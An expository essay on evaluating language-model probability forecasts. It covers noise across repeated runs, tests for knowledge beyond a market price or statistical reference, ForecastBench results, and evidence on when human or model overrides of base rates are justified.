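Two models with nearly the same score can have different mixtures of bias, information and noise. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five copies of gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 resolved questions from the news, using a different proper scoring rule for each copy. Each copy made eight forecasts per question, and training made the forecasts that scored better than the average of the eight more likely. In theory, all five rules reward the same honest probability, but they differ in which errors they punish most. For example, Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

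The researchers then tested each copy five times on 965 new questions, of which 28.5% resolved yes. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186. The BIN columns show each component's contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated score.

| Training rule | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
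| Brier | 0.1648 | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 6.4% | 2.2% | −0.4% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 3.7% | 3.7% | −1.6% |

Reduced bias accounted for more than half of the improvement in every copy of the model, but it was never the largest part of the improvement for the human forecasters. The untrained model's forecasts were probably too high in general, since training lowered many of them. An evaluator who saw the untrained model forecast above a base rate should therefore have suspected bias first.

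The copies trained on the logarithmic and Brier scores were almost equally accurate, but the log-trained copy had less noise and the Brier-trained copy had more information. Turtel and colleagues suggest that a low-noise model is better for someone who acts on single forecasts, while a noisier one may suit someone who can combine several. Their data slightly support this, since taking the median of five runs improved the Brier-trained copy by 0.0038 and the log-trained copy by 0.0026.

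Most of the comparison uses one training run per rule. When the researchers repeated the training three times for these two rules, the small difference in accuracy reversed, with averages of 0.1651 for the logarithmic rule and 0.1662 for the Brier rule, but the difference in information and noise remained. The results for the two beta rules are less certain because the sign of Beta(2,8)'s noise contribution depended on how the researchers combined the five runs.

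### Asking the same model again

An evaluator can see one part of the noise without a statistical model or outcomes by asking the same model the same question several times, in separate sessions, and comparing the answers. *Noise*, a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, calls this variation occasion noise. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) summarizes the book as saying that judges can also differ in the general level of their judgments and in how they respond to particular kinds of case. Repeating the question doesn't reveal a model's general level or fixed habits, because they are the same in every run.

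Suppose five runs on our bill give 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the bill passes, their average Brier score is 0.11, while the average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If the bill fails, the figures are 0.51 and 0.49. Either way, averaging the forecasts lowers the score by 0.02, which equals their variance. Alur and colleagues argue more generally that squared error penalizes large misses so heavily that the average forecast always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average.

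If V is the variance between runs, averaging m independent runs improves the expected score by V(1 − 1/m). Averaging five runs gives 80% of the possible gain, and averaging ten gives 90%. In Alur and colleagues' system, the average of ten runs scored 0.1140 and a single run scored 0.1182, which implies that runs on the same question typically differed from their average by about 7 percentage points. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports a larger gain for GPT-5.1 with web search, from 0.152 to 0.142, which implies a typical difference of about 10 points.

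Repeated runs also separate the two versions of model C, assuming that the muddled version makes its mix-ups afresh each time:

| | C overreacts | C is muddled |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between runs | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score of one run | 0.1775 | 0.1775 |
| Average of many runs | 0.1775 | 0.0775 |
| Average of many runs, recalibrated | 0.1375 | 0.0375 |

Averaging runs does not improve the version that overreacts. For the muddled version, it gives the likely events 50% and the unlikely ones 12.5%, when the right forecasts are 90% and 2.5%. These averages separate the two groups perfectly but are too close to the base rate, so recalibration has to push them away from it. Recalibrating single runs would have pulled the forecasts towards the base rate and improved the score only to 0.1375.

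The same thing happens with crowds of people. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that averaging untrained forecasters' probabilities improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise. Averaging also worsened the score by about 0.02, partly because averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues made their averaged forecasts more extreme, which improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

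When a system searches the web, its runs can differ because they find different evidence, as well as because of noise. On one question, this gave the forecasts from five runs of the system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* a standard deviation of 20 points. If one run finds the pledges for our bill and four don't, the average gives the pledges too little weight. Alur and colleagues had another model look for such disagreements and run new searches to settle them, which improved the score from 0.1140 with plain averaging to 0.1125. But in preliminary tests of the first system, a similar method did worse than averaging, so it isn't yet clear when this helps.

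### Stable answers that are wrong

A model can give consistent forecasts across runs and still be unreliable. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) asked a language model for three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated calls. The answers were therefore consistent, but model B in the last section could have been perfectly consistent too, even though it had no information.

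In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) had four models forecast whether 675 cancer drug trials would run to completion, and ran the forecasts six times for 150 of them. The typical standard deviation between runs was about 2 points. The models' average forecasts were between 66% and 71%, but 75% of the trials were completed. Averaging more runs would not have removed this bias of 4 to 10 points. The models also recognized many of the trials from their training data, which may have made their answers more stable than they would be for new events.

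*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a formula for what is left after averaging m samples from a language model:

Expected squared error = (average error)² + cV + (1 − c)V/m

Here V is the variance of the samples' errors around the average error, and c is the correlation between those errors. Only the last term shrinks as m grows. If the average error is 10 points, V is 0.01 and c is 0.5, a single run has an expected squared error of 0.02, and averaging more runs cannot reduce it below 0.015.

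Using several different models can remove errors that one model repeats, but not errors that they all share. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a test in which twelve models together forecast 31 yes/no questions about as well as 925 people. But the models' average forecasts were significantly above 50%, which the paper interprets as a shared tendency to say yes.

The median variation between runs can also hide occasional large jumps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the four models Fezzi tested, had about the same median standard deviation as the others. But it answered exactly 0% or 100% in 85% of trials, and in 21% of the repeated trials its answer jumped from one extreme to the other between runs. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always forecasting the base rate. To catch such jumps, an evaluator should look at the runs for each question separately. If ten runs on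 our bill all fall between 67% and 73%, noise between runs can't explain a 50-point departure from the base rate, though the model could still be overreacting to the same fact every time.

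## Testing for knowledge beyond the reference forecast

Even ten consistent runs don't show that the model knows anything the reference forecast leaves out. To find out, an evaluator has to look at both forecasts and the outcomes together. The question is whether the model's forecast still helps to predict the outcome for someone who already has the reference forecast and the features behind it. A feature is any recorded fact about a case, such as a bill's type. With Y for the outcome, M for the model's forecast, R for the reference forecast and X for the features, the model adds nothing if:

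P(Y = 1 | M, R, X) = P(Y = 1 | R, X)

### A worse forecaster can add information

Asking who scores better is a different question. Suppose a statistical model and a language model forecast the same 400 bills, with these invented results:

| Statistical model | Language model | Bills | Passed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 150 | 21 | 14% |
| 20% | 90% | 50 | 19 | 38% |
| 60% | 10% | 100 | 44 | 44% |
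| 60% | 90% | 100 | 76 | 76% |

The statistical model is well calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.200. The language model's forecasts are far too extreme, and it scores 0.250, no better than forecasting 50% every time. Even perfect recalibration would only improve its score to 0.207. Yet among bills given a 20% chance by the statistical model, 38% pass when the language model's forecast is 90%, and only 14% pass when it is 10%. Someone who looked at both forecasts and used the matching share in the last column as their own forecast would score 0.182, better than either model alone.

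Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describe a similar case in which an outcome depends on a recorded factor, a hidden factor and luck. An algorithm uses the recorded factor precisely but has no access to the hidden one. An expert sees both, but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be much more accurate than the expert, even after the best straight-line correction of the expert's forecasts, although only the expert's forecasts contain information about the hidden factor.

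### One regression with both forecasts

The most common test fits the outcomes to both forecasts at once:

Log odds of the outcome = a + b × (log odds of R) + c × (log odds of M)

The evaluator fits this equation with and without the last term, and compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the actual outcomes. The gain in likelihood is the difference in average log probability, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. For the 400 bills, b is about 0.9, c is about 0.3 and the gain is 0.043 nats per bill, so adding the language model raises the probability given to the actual outcome by about 4% on average. If the language model gave 70% to a bill that the statistical model put at 20%, the fitted equation would give about 29%.

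A test needs roughly 3.9/g independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of g nats at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 90 questions for a gain of 0.043 nats and about 3,900 for a gain of 0.001.

A simpler version takes a weighted average of the two forecasts. If the model gets weight w, and D is the average squared difference between the two forecasts, then:

Brier score of the blend = w × (model's score) + (1 − w) × (reference's score) − w(1 − w)D

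Some blend will therefore beat the reference whenever the model's score is worse than the reference's by less than D. In the example, D is 0.15 and the model's score is 0.05 worse. The best blend gives the language model a weight of one third and scores 0.183.

Adding even a worthless forecast to the regression improves the fit by about 1/(2N) nats on average with N questions, so the evaluator should subtract that amount or test the equation on new questions. With 50 questions the correction is 0.01 nats, ten times the smaller gain above. If the model's forecasts closely follow the reference, weight can shift between b and c with almost no change in fit, so the gain in fit is a better guide than the size of c.

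A forecaster who is reliably wrong also produces a gain, but with a negative c, so the evaluator should check the sign of c. The equation also corrects only simple biases in the reference. Market prices often have more complicated biases, and a model's forecasts can seem informative because they happen to correct them.

### Swapping forecasts between matched cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues proposed a test called ExpertTest that doesn't need an equation linking forecasts to outcomes. It works as follows:

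1. Pair cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Calculate the forecaster's loss on the paired cases, for example with the Brier score.
3. Swap the two forecasts in each pair with probability one half, and calculate the loss again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and count how often the loss is as low as it was with the real forecasts.

If the forecaster knows nothing beyond the features, swapping the forecasts of two cases that look identical in the data should lower the loss about as often as it raises it. If the actual loss is lower than almost all the losses after swapping, the forecaster was telling such cases apart. Suppose we pair the 400 bills at random within each value of the statistical forecast. About 34 of the 200 possible swaps would raise the language model's loss and about 9 would lower it, which would be very unlikely by chance.

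The test is exact only when the paired cases are identical. If they differ slightly, a forecaster can seem to have private knowledge just by reacting to the difference, and the formal guarantee weakens quickly as the number of pairs grows. For example, if the features alone let someone guess which forecast belongs to which case 50.1% of the time instead of 50%, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate rises by 39 percentage points with 500 pairs. This is a worst case, but it shows why the method works better with a few coarse features than with many exact measurements, on which few cases match.

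### Physicians and a nine-item score

Alur, Laine and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 patients who came to three US hospital emergency rooms between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A physician had to decide whether to admit each patient. The reference was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and combines nine items, including blood pressure, haemoglobin and signs of liver disease. Guidelines say that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home.

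The researchers treated admission as a forecast of a bad outcome, which they defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. In the table, sensitivity is the share of these patients who would be admitted under the rule, and specificity is the share of the others who would be sent home.

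| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

All three rules are more accurate than the physicians, but accuracy counts an unnecessary admission and a missed emergency equally. The most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome.

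The researchers then formed 500 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine items and swapped the physicians' two decisions within each pair. In 477 pairs, the swap didn't change the number of errors, because the physicians had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. In the other 23, the physicians had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Swapping raised the number of errors in 21 of these pairs and lowered it in 2, which means the physicians had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome 21 times out of 23. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about once in 30,000 attempts.

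With 100 pairs the counts were 5 and 1, which could be chance. With 1,000 identical pairs they were 42 and 2.

This is good evidence that the physicians' decisions reflected information missing from the nine items. The physicians may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and aren't part of the score. They may also have used the exact blood results, which the score sorts into broad ranges. The researchers report similar results when they define the features differently.

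A more serious problem is that admission may affect the outcome, since patients already in hospital may be more likely to get an urgent procedure. Alur, Laine and colleagues point out that a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure. That reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and they say their method doesn't handle forecasts that influence outcomes.

The result also doesn't measure how much the physicians knew. Since they admitted 86% of patients, few pairs could reveal a difference. The result does show that replacing the physicians with the score would lose some information, even though the score gives more accurate decisions.

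### Cross-calibration

Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, develop a stricter form of calibration that takes account of other forecasters. For yes/no events, forecaster A is cross-calibrated with respect to forecaster B if A's probability is still correct once we know both forecasts. Of the events A gives a 20% chance, about 20% should happen whatever probability B gives.

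The statistical model in our example passes the ordinary test but fails this one. Of the bills it gives a 20% chance of passing, 20% pass overall, but 38% pass among those the language model gives a 90% chance. The language model's forecasts therefore contain information that the statistical model's forecasts lack. If the statistical model had passed this test, an evaluator could have ignored the language model. Two forecasters can both pass only if their forecasts always agree. In this example the language model fails too, so nobody should use its forecasts alone.

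Cross-calibration is stricter than the regression test, which recalibrates the reference before testing whether the model adds anything. Cross-calibration requires a to be 0, b to be 1 and c to be 0, so a reference can fail just because its probabilities are too high.

Checking every combination of forecasts takes an enormous amount of data. Feinberg and Stewart proposed such a test in 2008, dividing each forecaster's probabilities into ranges. Two forecasters with five ranges each produce 25 combinations, some of them rare. Strähl and Ziegel simulated a forecaster who knew the true probabilities and so should have passed. The forecaster passed 11% of the time with 10,000 forecasts and 85% of the time with a million.

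They developed regression-based tests that need far less. In one simulation, a forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution of a quantity competed with one who also knew its current average. With 50 forecasts, an ordinary calibration test rejected the less-informed forecaster 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. The cross-calibration test rejected it 99.7% of the time. When the better forecaster's only advantage was knowing how spread out the outcomes would be, the cross-calibration test's rejection rate fell to 16% with 50 forecasts and 53% with 200.

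### Knowledge beyond which facts?

All these tests show only whether a forecast adds information beyond the features the evaluator includes. If a model simply forecasts the pass rate for each type of bill, its forecasts will add a great deal of information to the pooled rate of 20%, but none once the evaluator includes the type of bill. Evaluators should therefore report a positive result with the features the test held fixed, for example "the model's forecasts contain information beyond the type of bill".

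The result also depends on whether the evaluator holds fixed the reference forecast or the features behind it. A statistical model might have a bill's sponsor in its data but use it poorly. A language model that uses the same fact better will add information to the statistical forecast, but not to the full set of features. This still counts as private knowledge, but only information beyond the full set of features is unavailable to every algorithm trained on them.

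A model that has seen leaked answers passes these tests easily, because no reference forecast contains the outcome. A model can also pass because its forecast is more recent. If the price is from Monday and the model's forecast is from Friday, the model may add only four days of news. A negative result is weak evidence when there are few questions or the model's forecasts are noisy, since the test can miss real knowledge.

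### Mistakes that private knowledge can't excuse

Private knowledge can serve as an excuse for an apparent mistake. When a judge releases a defendant who looks risky on paper, perhaps the judge saw something in court that the file leaves out. In a report on New York City judges, UChicago Crime Lab (2024) explains that a decision that looks mistaken may reflect either the judge's preferences or information missing from the data. The report uses a framework from the economist Ashesh Rambachan. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) sets out conditions under which researchers can still detect systematic mistakes by judges, doctors and managers, and derives a statistical test.

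Suppose, for example, that a judge wants to detain every defendant whose risk of missing trial is above a certain level, which is the same for everyone. If the judge estimates risk accurately, the people released must on average be below that level and the people detained above it, however much the judge knows. If 40% of the younger defendants whom the judge releases miss their trials, the level must be at least 40%. But if at most 25% of the older defendants whom the judge detains would have missed theirs, the level can't be above 25%. No private information can reconcile the two, so the judge must be misjudging risk.

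This argument depends on strong assumptions. A judge who is deliberately stricter with older defendants could produce the same figures without misjudging risk. Nobody observes what detained people would have done if released, so researchers have to estimate bounds on it.

The reasoning is simpler for a model that states probabilities, because there is no hidden threshold and its forecasts for each type of bill it can recognise should average to that type's pass rate. If its forecasts for opposition bills average 30% and only 8% of a large number pass, no knowledge about particular bills can justify the gap. An evaluator can find both this mistake and real information beyond the reference forecast in the same model.

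### Market prices on ForecastBench

Much of the evidence on what AI systems add to market prices comes from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a continuing benchmark whose questions are all about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the outcomes. Its market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. The organisers generate its dataset questions automatically from regularly updated records, for example whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

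The organisers publish new questions every two weeks. As of August 2026, each round had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, according to the forum post *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). Forecasters give one probability for each market question, and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

Each market question comes with the price or crowd forecast from the day the organisers built the set, ten days before forecasts are due. The superforecasters who took part in July 2024 had these prices too. ForecastBench also runs its own selection of models with and without them. Dominus reports the results on an index, and they correspond to Brier scores of about 0.24 without the price and 0.10 with it. Seeing the price greatly improved the models' forecasts, but copying it would have scored better still, at about 0.085.

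Some entries probably do little more than copy the market price. Dominus found that one of the leading entries gave forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price 67% of the time, but says this doesn't prove copying. About half of the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster will be close to the price.

### What AI forecasts add to a price

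In the best-known positive result, Alur and colleagues combined the Bridgewater system's forecasts with market prices on 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology. The system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111, but a weighted average of the two scored 0.106. The best weights were about one third on the system and two thirds on the price. Like the language model in our example, the system was less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the price was more accurate than using the price alone.

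The questions came from only 322 markets, each used at five dates with the same outcome, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. The test was also a backtest with web search, so the system could have found leaked answers. Finding them for about 8% of the questions would be enough to explain the improvement, provided its other forecasts did not make accuracy worse.

On 76 ForecastBench market questions, the regression gave the best weights as 0.87 on the system's forecast and 0.14 on the market price. The price received little weight because the system had already used it in making its forecast. Using the price improved the system's score from 0.085 to 0.075, while the price alone scored 0.096.

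Other attempts at blending have had mixed results. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studied markets on which words executives would say on earnings calls, and found that combining a language model's forecast with the market price improved predictions. *ForecastGym* (2026) found no such gain. The average forecast of four models scored 0.219, the market scored 0.176, and a blend with 80% of the weight on the market scored 0.179, slightly worse than the market alone. The formula for blends then gives a D of about 0.035. The models' score was worse than the market's by 0.043, which is more than D, so no weighted average would have beaten the market.

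The largest study of this question is *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint from Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems. It uses about 371,000 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. For each version of each model, the researchers ran the regression on both forecasts and subtracted 1/(2N) from the gain. The gain averaged 0.0046 nats before this correction and about 0.001 after it, and it did not rise with newer models.

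The same method gave a very different result for people. In the July 2024 round, the only one with published human forecasts, 23 superforecasters added about 0.09 nats each on average. The models might have had a harder set, so the researchers also compared both groups on the same 56 questions. The superforecasters were ahead by 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

I would trust the result for models more than the result for people.

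Each superforecaster answered only about 28 market questions, too few for the 1/(2N) correction to be reliable. In this study the market price scored 0.131 on the superforecasters' 56 questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 on 57 questions from the same round, using the price on the day forecasts were due. One extra question can't explain that gap, so Vaticinus Research probably used the older price. If so, part of the superforecasters' 0.09 nats may come from ten days of news that the older price didn't reflect.

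The result for models is also limited because ForecastBench ran them with fixed prompts, only some of which included news articles, so they often had less recent information than the traders. Systems from outside teams, many with research tools, did slightly better, at 0.004 nats, but that advantage almost disappears without their best round. The study also doesn't cover models released since May 2026 or markets where few people trade.

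### Why subtracting the price's score can't change a ranking

Subtracting each forecaster's Brier score from the price's, as a way to reward private knowledge, can't change the ranking if everyone answers the same questions. Each score is subtracted from the same number. For example, if the price scores 0.11 and three models score 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, their advantages over the price are 0.01, −0.01 and −0.04, which puts them in the same order.

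Vaticinus Research confirmed this in all 25 rounds. In July 2024, the market price beat all 130 versions of the models. GPT-4o with the price in its prompt had the smallest disadvantage, and its corrected gain in likelihood was slightly below zero. It would have ranked first in a table of "advantage over the market" because it followed the market most closely.

The gain in likelihood is the right measure of knowledge beyond the reference forecast, but it is too noisy to rank individual models. When Vaticinus Research split the questions into random halves, rankings by likelihood gain correlated at only 0.09 between the halves, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. The gain is more useful for large groups of forecasts.

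Subtracting the market price's score does provide a meaningful zero, which is the score for repeating the price. Dominus calls this the "copier line" and tested 527 ForecastBench entries against it. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were reliably worse than the price and none was reliably better. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest to being reliably better. Both would pass a single test without the correction, and Dominus argues that leaving it out is fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

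Dominus overstates how many did worse than the price they were shown when it puts the number at 442. The scores in the test subtract the result of a newer price, from the day forecasts were due. On questions with both prices, the newer one scored 0.077, better than the 0.084 for the one shown, so an entry that copied the price it saw would already be behind. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 239 did no better than the newer price and 204, still a majority, did no better than the price shown.

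A forecast can also score worse than the price and still add information to it. The language model in our example would be well below the copier line, but it improved the statistical forecast.

### Nothing beyond the price, much beyond the base rate

A model that adds no information to a market price may still add a lot to the base rate. Suppose traders have found the same evidence as the calibrated model that gave 20 of 100 bills a 70% chance and the rest 7.5%, so they make the same forecasts. The model then adds 0 nats to the price, but it adds about 0.17 nats to the base rate of 20%, almost twice what the superforecasters added to the price.

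The four Claude models that beat the overall yes-rate on Polymarket questions had no access to prices, so their result is consistent with the near-zero gains on ForecastBench. A price already reflects much of what an informed news reader would know. Someone who has a good price may have little use for such a model, but most questions have no market.

The evaluator should rule out copying by collecting forecasts before showing the model any market price and by blocking price pages from its searches. If the model then gives our bill 70% and traders have it at 68%, the model's forecast adds almost no information beyond the price. But the agreement is evidence that most of the model's 50-point departure from the base rate is justified, unless the model and the traders have made the same mistake.

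## Examining a single departure

If no market covers our bill and the vote is next week, the evaluator has to judge the 70% forecast before the outcome is known. The model's past record shows how far to trust its departures in general, but not whether it has a good reason for this one. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when a reason is good enough to overrule a statistical forecast.

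### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the forecasts of experts with those of formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In Meehl's best-known example, a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that the person has just broken a leg. Even if the formula gives a probability of 90%, a sensible observer would abandon that forecast. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind the formula may not include one, but we know from other situations how they affect people's plans.

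This override is safe because anyone can check the fact, the formula doesn't already include it, and it is nearly decisive. To justify lowering the forecast from 90% to 5%, a fresh fracture would have to be 171 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go to the cinema, which is plausible. Most facts are much weaker evidence. If looking tired is twice as common among people who stay at home, seeing it should lower the forecast only from 90% to 82%.

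An observer who spots every real exception to a formula can still do worse than the formula by seeing exceptions that aren't there. Suppose the formula predicts that each of 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and 900 do. Ten of the 100 who stay at home have broken legs. An observer spots all ten, but also wrongly sees an equally serious obstacle for 40 other people, about 36 of whom go. The observer's 50 overrides therefore correct about 14 predictions and introduce about 36 errors.

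### How good people's overrides are

Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that experts see too many exceptions to a formula. When experts were free to change a formula's conclusions, their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. Meehl's later summary of 136 studies, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, also favours formulas, since informal judgment was more accurate in at most 5% of the studies. But those studies compared formulas with informal judgment, so they don't directly measure how good experts' overrides are.

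*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured this for bail judges in a large US city. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. A judge might override it just to release more or fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They estimated what detained defendants would have done if released by comparing strict and lenient judges, who received similar defendants because the court assigned cases almost at random.

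Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average, a 15% increase. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference between the judges probably came from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Angelova and colleagues consider this evidence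 about the judges' reasons only suggestive.

Hiring managers show a similar pattern. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to NBER's summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether each applicant was in the top, middle or bottom group, and relying on the test made new employees stay about 15% longer. Managers who appeared to go against the test more often made worse hires on average.

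Other studies are more favourable to human judgment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined how staff at a child maltreatment hotline used a risk score when deciding which calls to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. So they could often sense an error, but this doesn't show that their overrides were right overall. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found suggestive evidence that students did better because college advisers went beyond an algorithm's advice, using what they learned by talking to the students.

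All of this evidence is about people, and a language model might see too many reasons to depart from the base rate or too few. An evaluator should first check how the same model's earlier departures of similar size turned out. Even among judges with the same job and the same algorithm, a general rule against overrides would have been wrong for one judge in ten.

### How far the evidence should move the forecast

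Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula for the last step of their outside-view procedure, in which an expert moves an intuitive forecast towards the average of the reference class. The expert multiplies the forecast's distance from the average by the correlation between such forecasts and outcomes. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books sell 4,000 on average. About 80% of the time, the editor would correctly guess which of two manuscripts will sell more. Random guesses would be right 50% of the time, so they convert 80% into a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

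An expert might object that this method will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky accept this, but reply that a fallible forecaster can predict a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional, which is the same problem as imaginary broken legs.

The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is the right multiplier for a departure from the base rate only if the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, and good probability forecasts vary less. Model A in the section on scoring is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, so multiplying by the correlation would halve its departures and make its forecasts worse. For probabilities, the right multiplier is the regression slope from that section.

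This correction treats our bill like the model's average case. If the model names a specific fact, we can ask how strong that fact would have to be. The likelihood ratio it needs is the odds of the forecast divided by the odds of the base rate, which came to 9.3 for our bill:

| Base rate | To reach 50% | To reach 70% | To reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 44 | 361 |
| 20% | 4 | 9.3 | 76 |
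| 40% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 28.5 |

The evaluator then estimates how strong the evidence is. Suppose half of the bills that pass had pledges from a majority beforehand, compared with 2.5% of the bills that fail. The likelihood ratio is 20, which would raise our bill's chance of passing from 20% to 83%. But the model has only read a newspaper report of the pledges. If newspapers report majority pledges for 90% of the bills that have them and for 5% of those that don't, the report's likelihood ratio is only 6.7, and the right forecast is 62.5%. Most bills don't have majority pledges, so even a low rate of false reports weakens the evidence substantially.

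Several weaker facts can also add up. Three facts with a ratio of 2.1 each would move the forecast from 20% to 70% if they are independent both among bills that pass and among bills that fail. Pledges and the party leader's sponsorship are not independent, because members often pledge their votes to please the leader. Multiplying their ratios would count some of the same support twice.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a forecasting system that makes a language model show this calculation. The model first derives a base probability, usually from a statistical formula. It then lists facts that the base probability doesn't cover, merges those with a common cause, and gives each one a likelihood ratio. The program multiplies the ratios. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the system had a Brier score of 0.123 on Polymarket questions from April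 and May 2026, compared with 0.134 for the same model when it searched and reasoned freely and 0.149 for the market price.

Much of that advantage came from a better starting point. On 369 questions about whether a value such as a stock price would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.098, and adding facts improved the score only to 0.094. A simple formula for price movements also beat the market price on the stock questions examined, so this success is weak evidence about performance on questions like ours, which have no such formula.

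Writing down the likelihood ratios also lets an evaluator check them later. For questions about stock prices, Cao and colleagues had a language model compare each ratio with what happened afterwards. It judged that 73% of the facts pointed in the right direction and that 66% had about the right strength. GPT-5.4 overstated a fact's strength much more often than it understated it. These judgments depend on hindsight, and even correctly weighted evidence sometimes points the wrong way. When the starting odds are even, a fact with a ratio of 2 does so a third of the time.

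### Patterns whose cause has gone

A model can also stay too close to past patterns, the opposite of base-rate neglect. *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think*, a blog post from FutureSearch, a company that offers AI forecasts, describes three failures by agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer Anthropic models have since replaced.

The first question was whether the EU would amend its nuclear sanctions on Iran again between October 15 and the end of 2025. It had done so in February, April, July and September, and the agent gave a 95% chance in each of two runs. The next amendment came in March 2026. The September package had been a complete overhaul, timed to a deadline in mid-October, which left little reason to act again that year. The agent had found this and noted that the package might reduce the need for more action, but it decided that a pause would contradict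 the pattern.

The pattern alone supports 95% only if the amendments follow a regular schedule. If they came at random times at the same average rate, the chance of at least one more in those eleven weeks would be about 66%. Suppose the overhaul was evidence against another amendment, with a likelihood ratio of 3. A forecast that started at 95% should then fall to 86%, and one that started at 66% should fall to 39%. The agent therefore needed to ask why the amendments had been so regular before it relied on their timing.

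The second question was whether at least 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. No mayoral election had reached that number since 2001, and the agent gave it a 25% chance. But those elections had been uncompetitive, and turnout in the 2025 primary had already matched that of recent general elections. FutureSearch puts the final turnout at 2.2 million.

The third failure involved a trend instead of a base rate. The Argentine peso had lost 6.5% in five days, and the agent gave an 85% chance that it would be down at least 8% by the end of the year. An election was six days away, and a win for the leading side would probably strengthen the currency. That side won, the peso rose about 10% the next day, and it ended the year down about 5%.

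The writer found these cases while looking through failed forecasts, so the cases can't show how often the agents make this mistake. Of 1,000 calibrated forecasts of 95%, about 50 will fail, and in hindsight many of those will have a warning sign that the forecaster underrated. The writer reports seeing this error more often than its reverse but gives no counts. To measure how often it happens, someone who doesn't know the outcomes would have to collect all the forecasts that relied on a pattern whose cause seemed to have gone, including those where the pattern continued.

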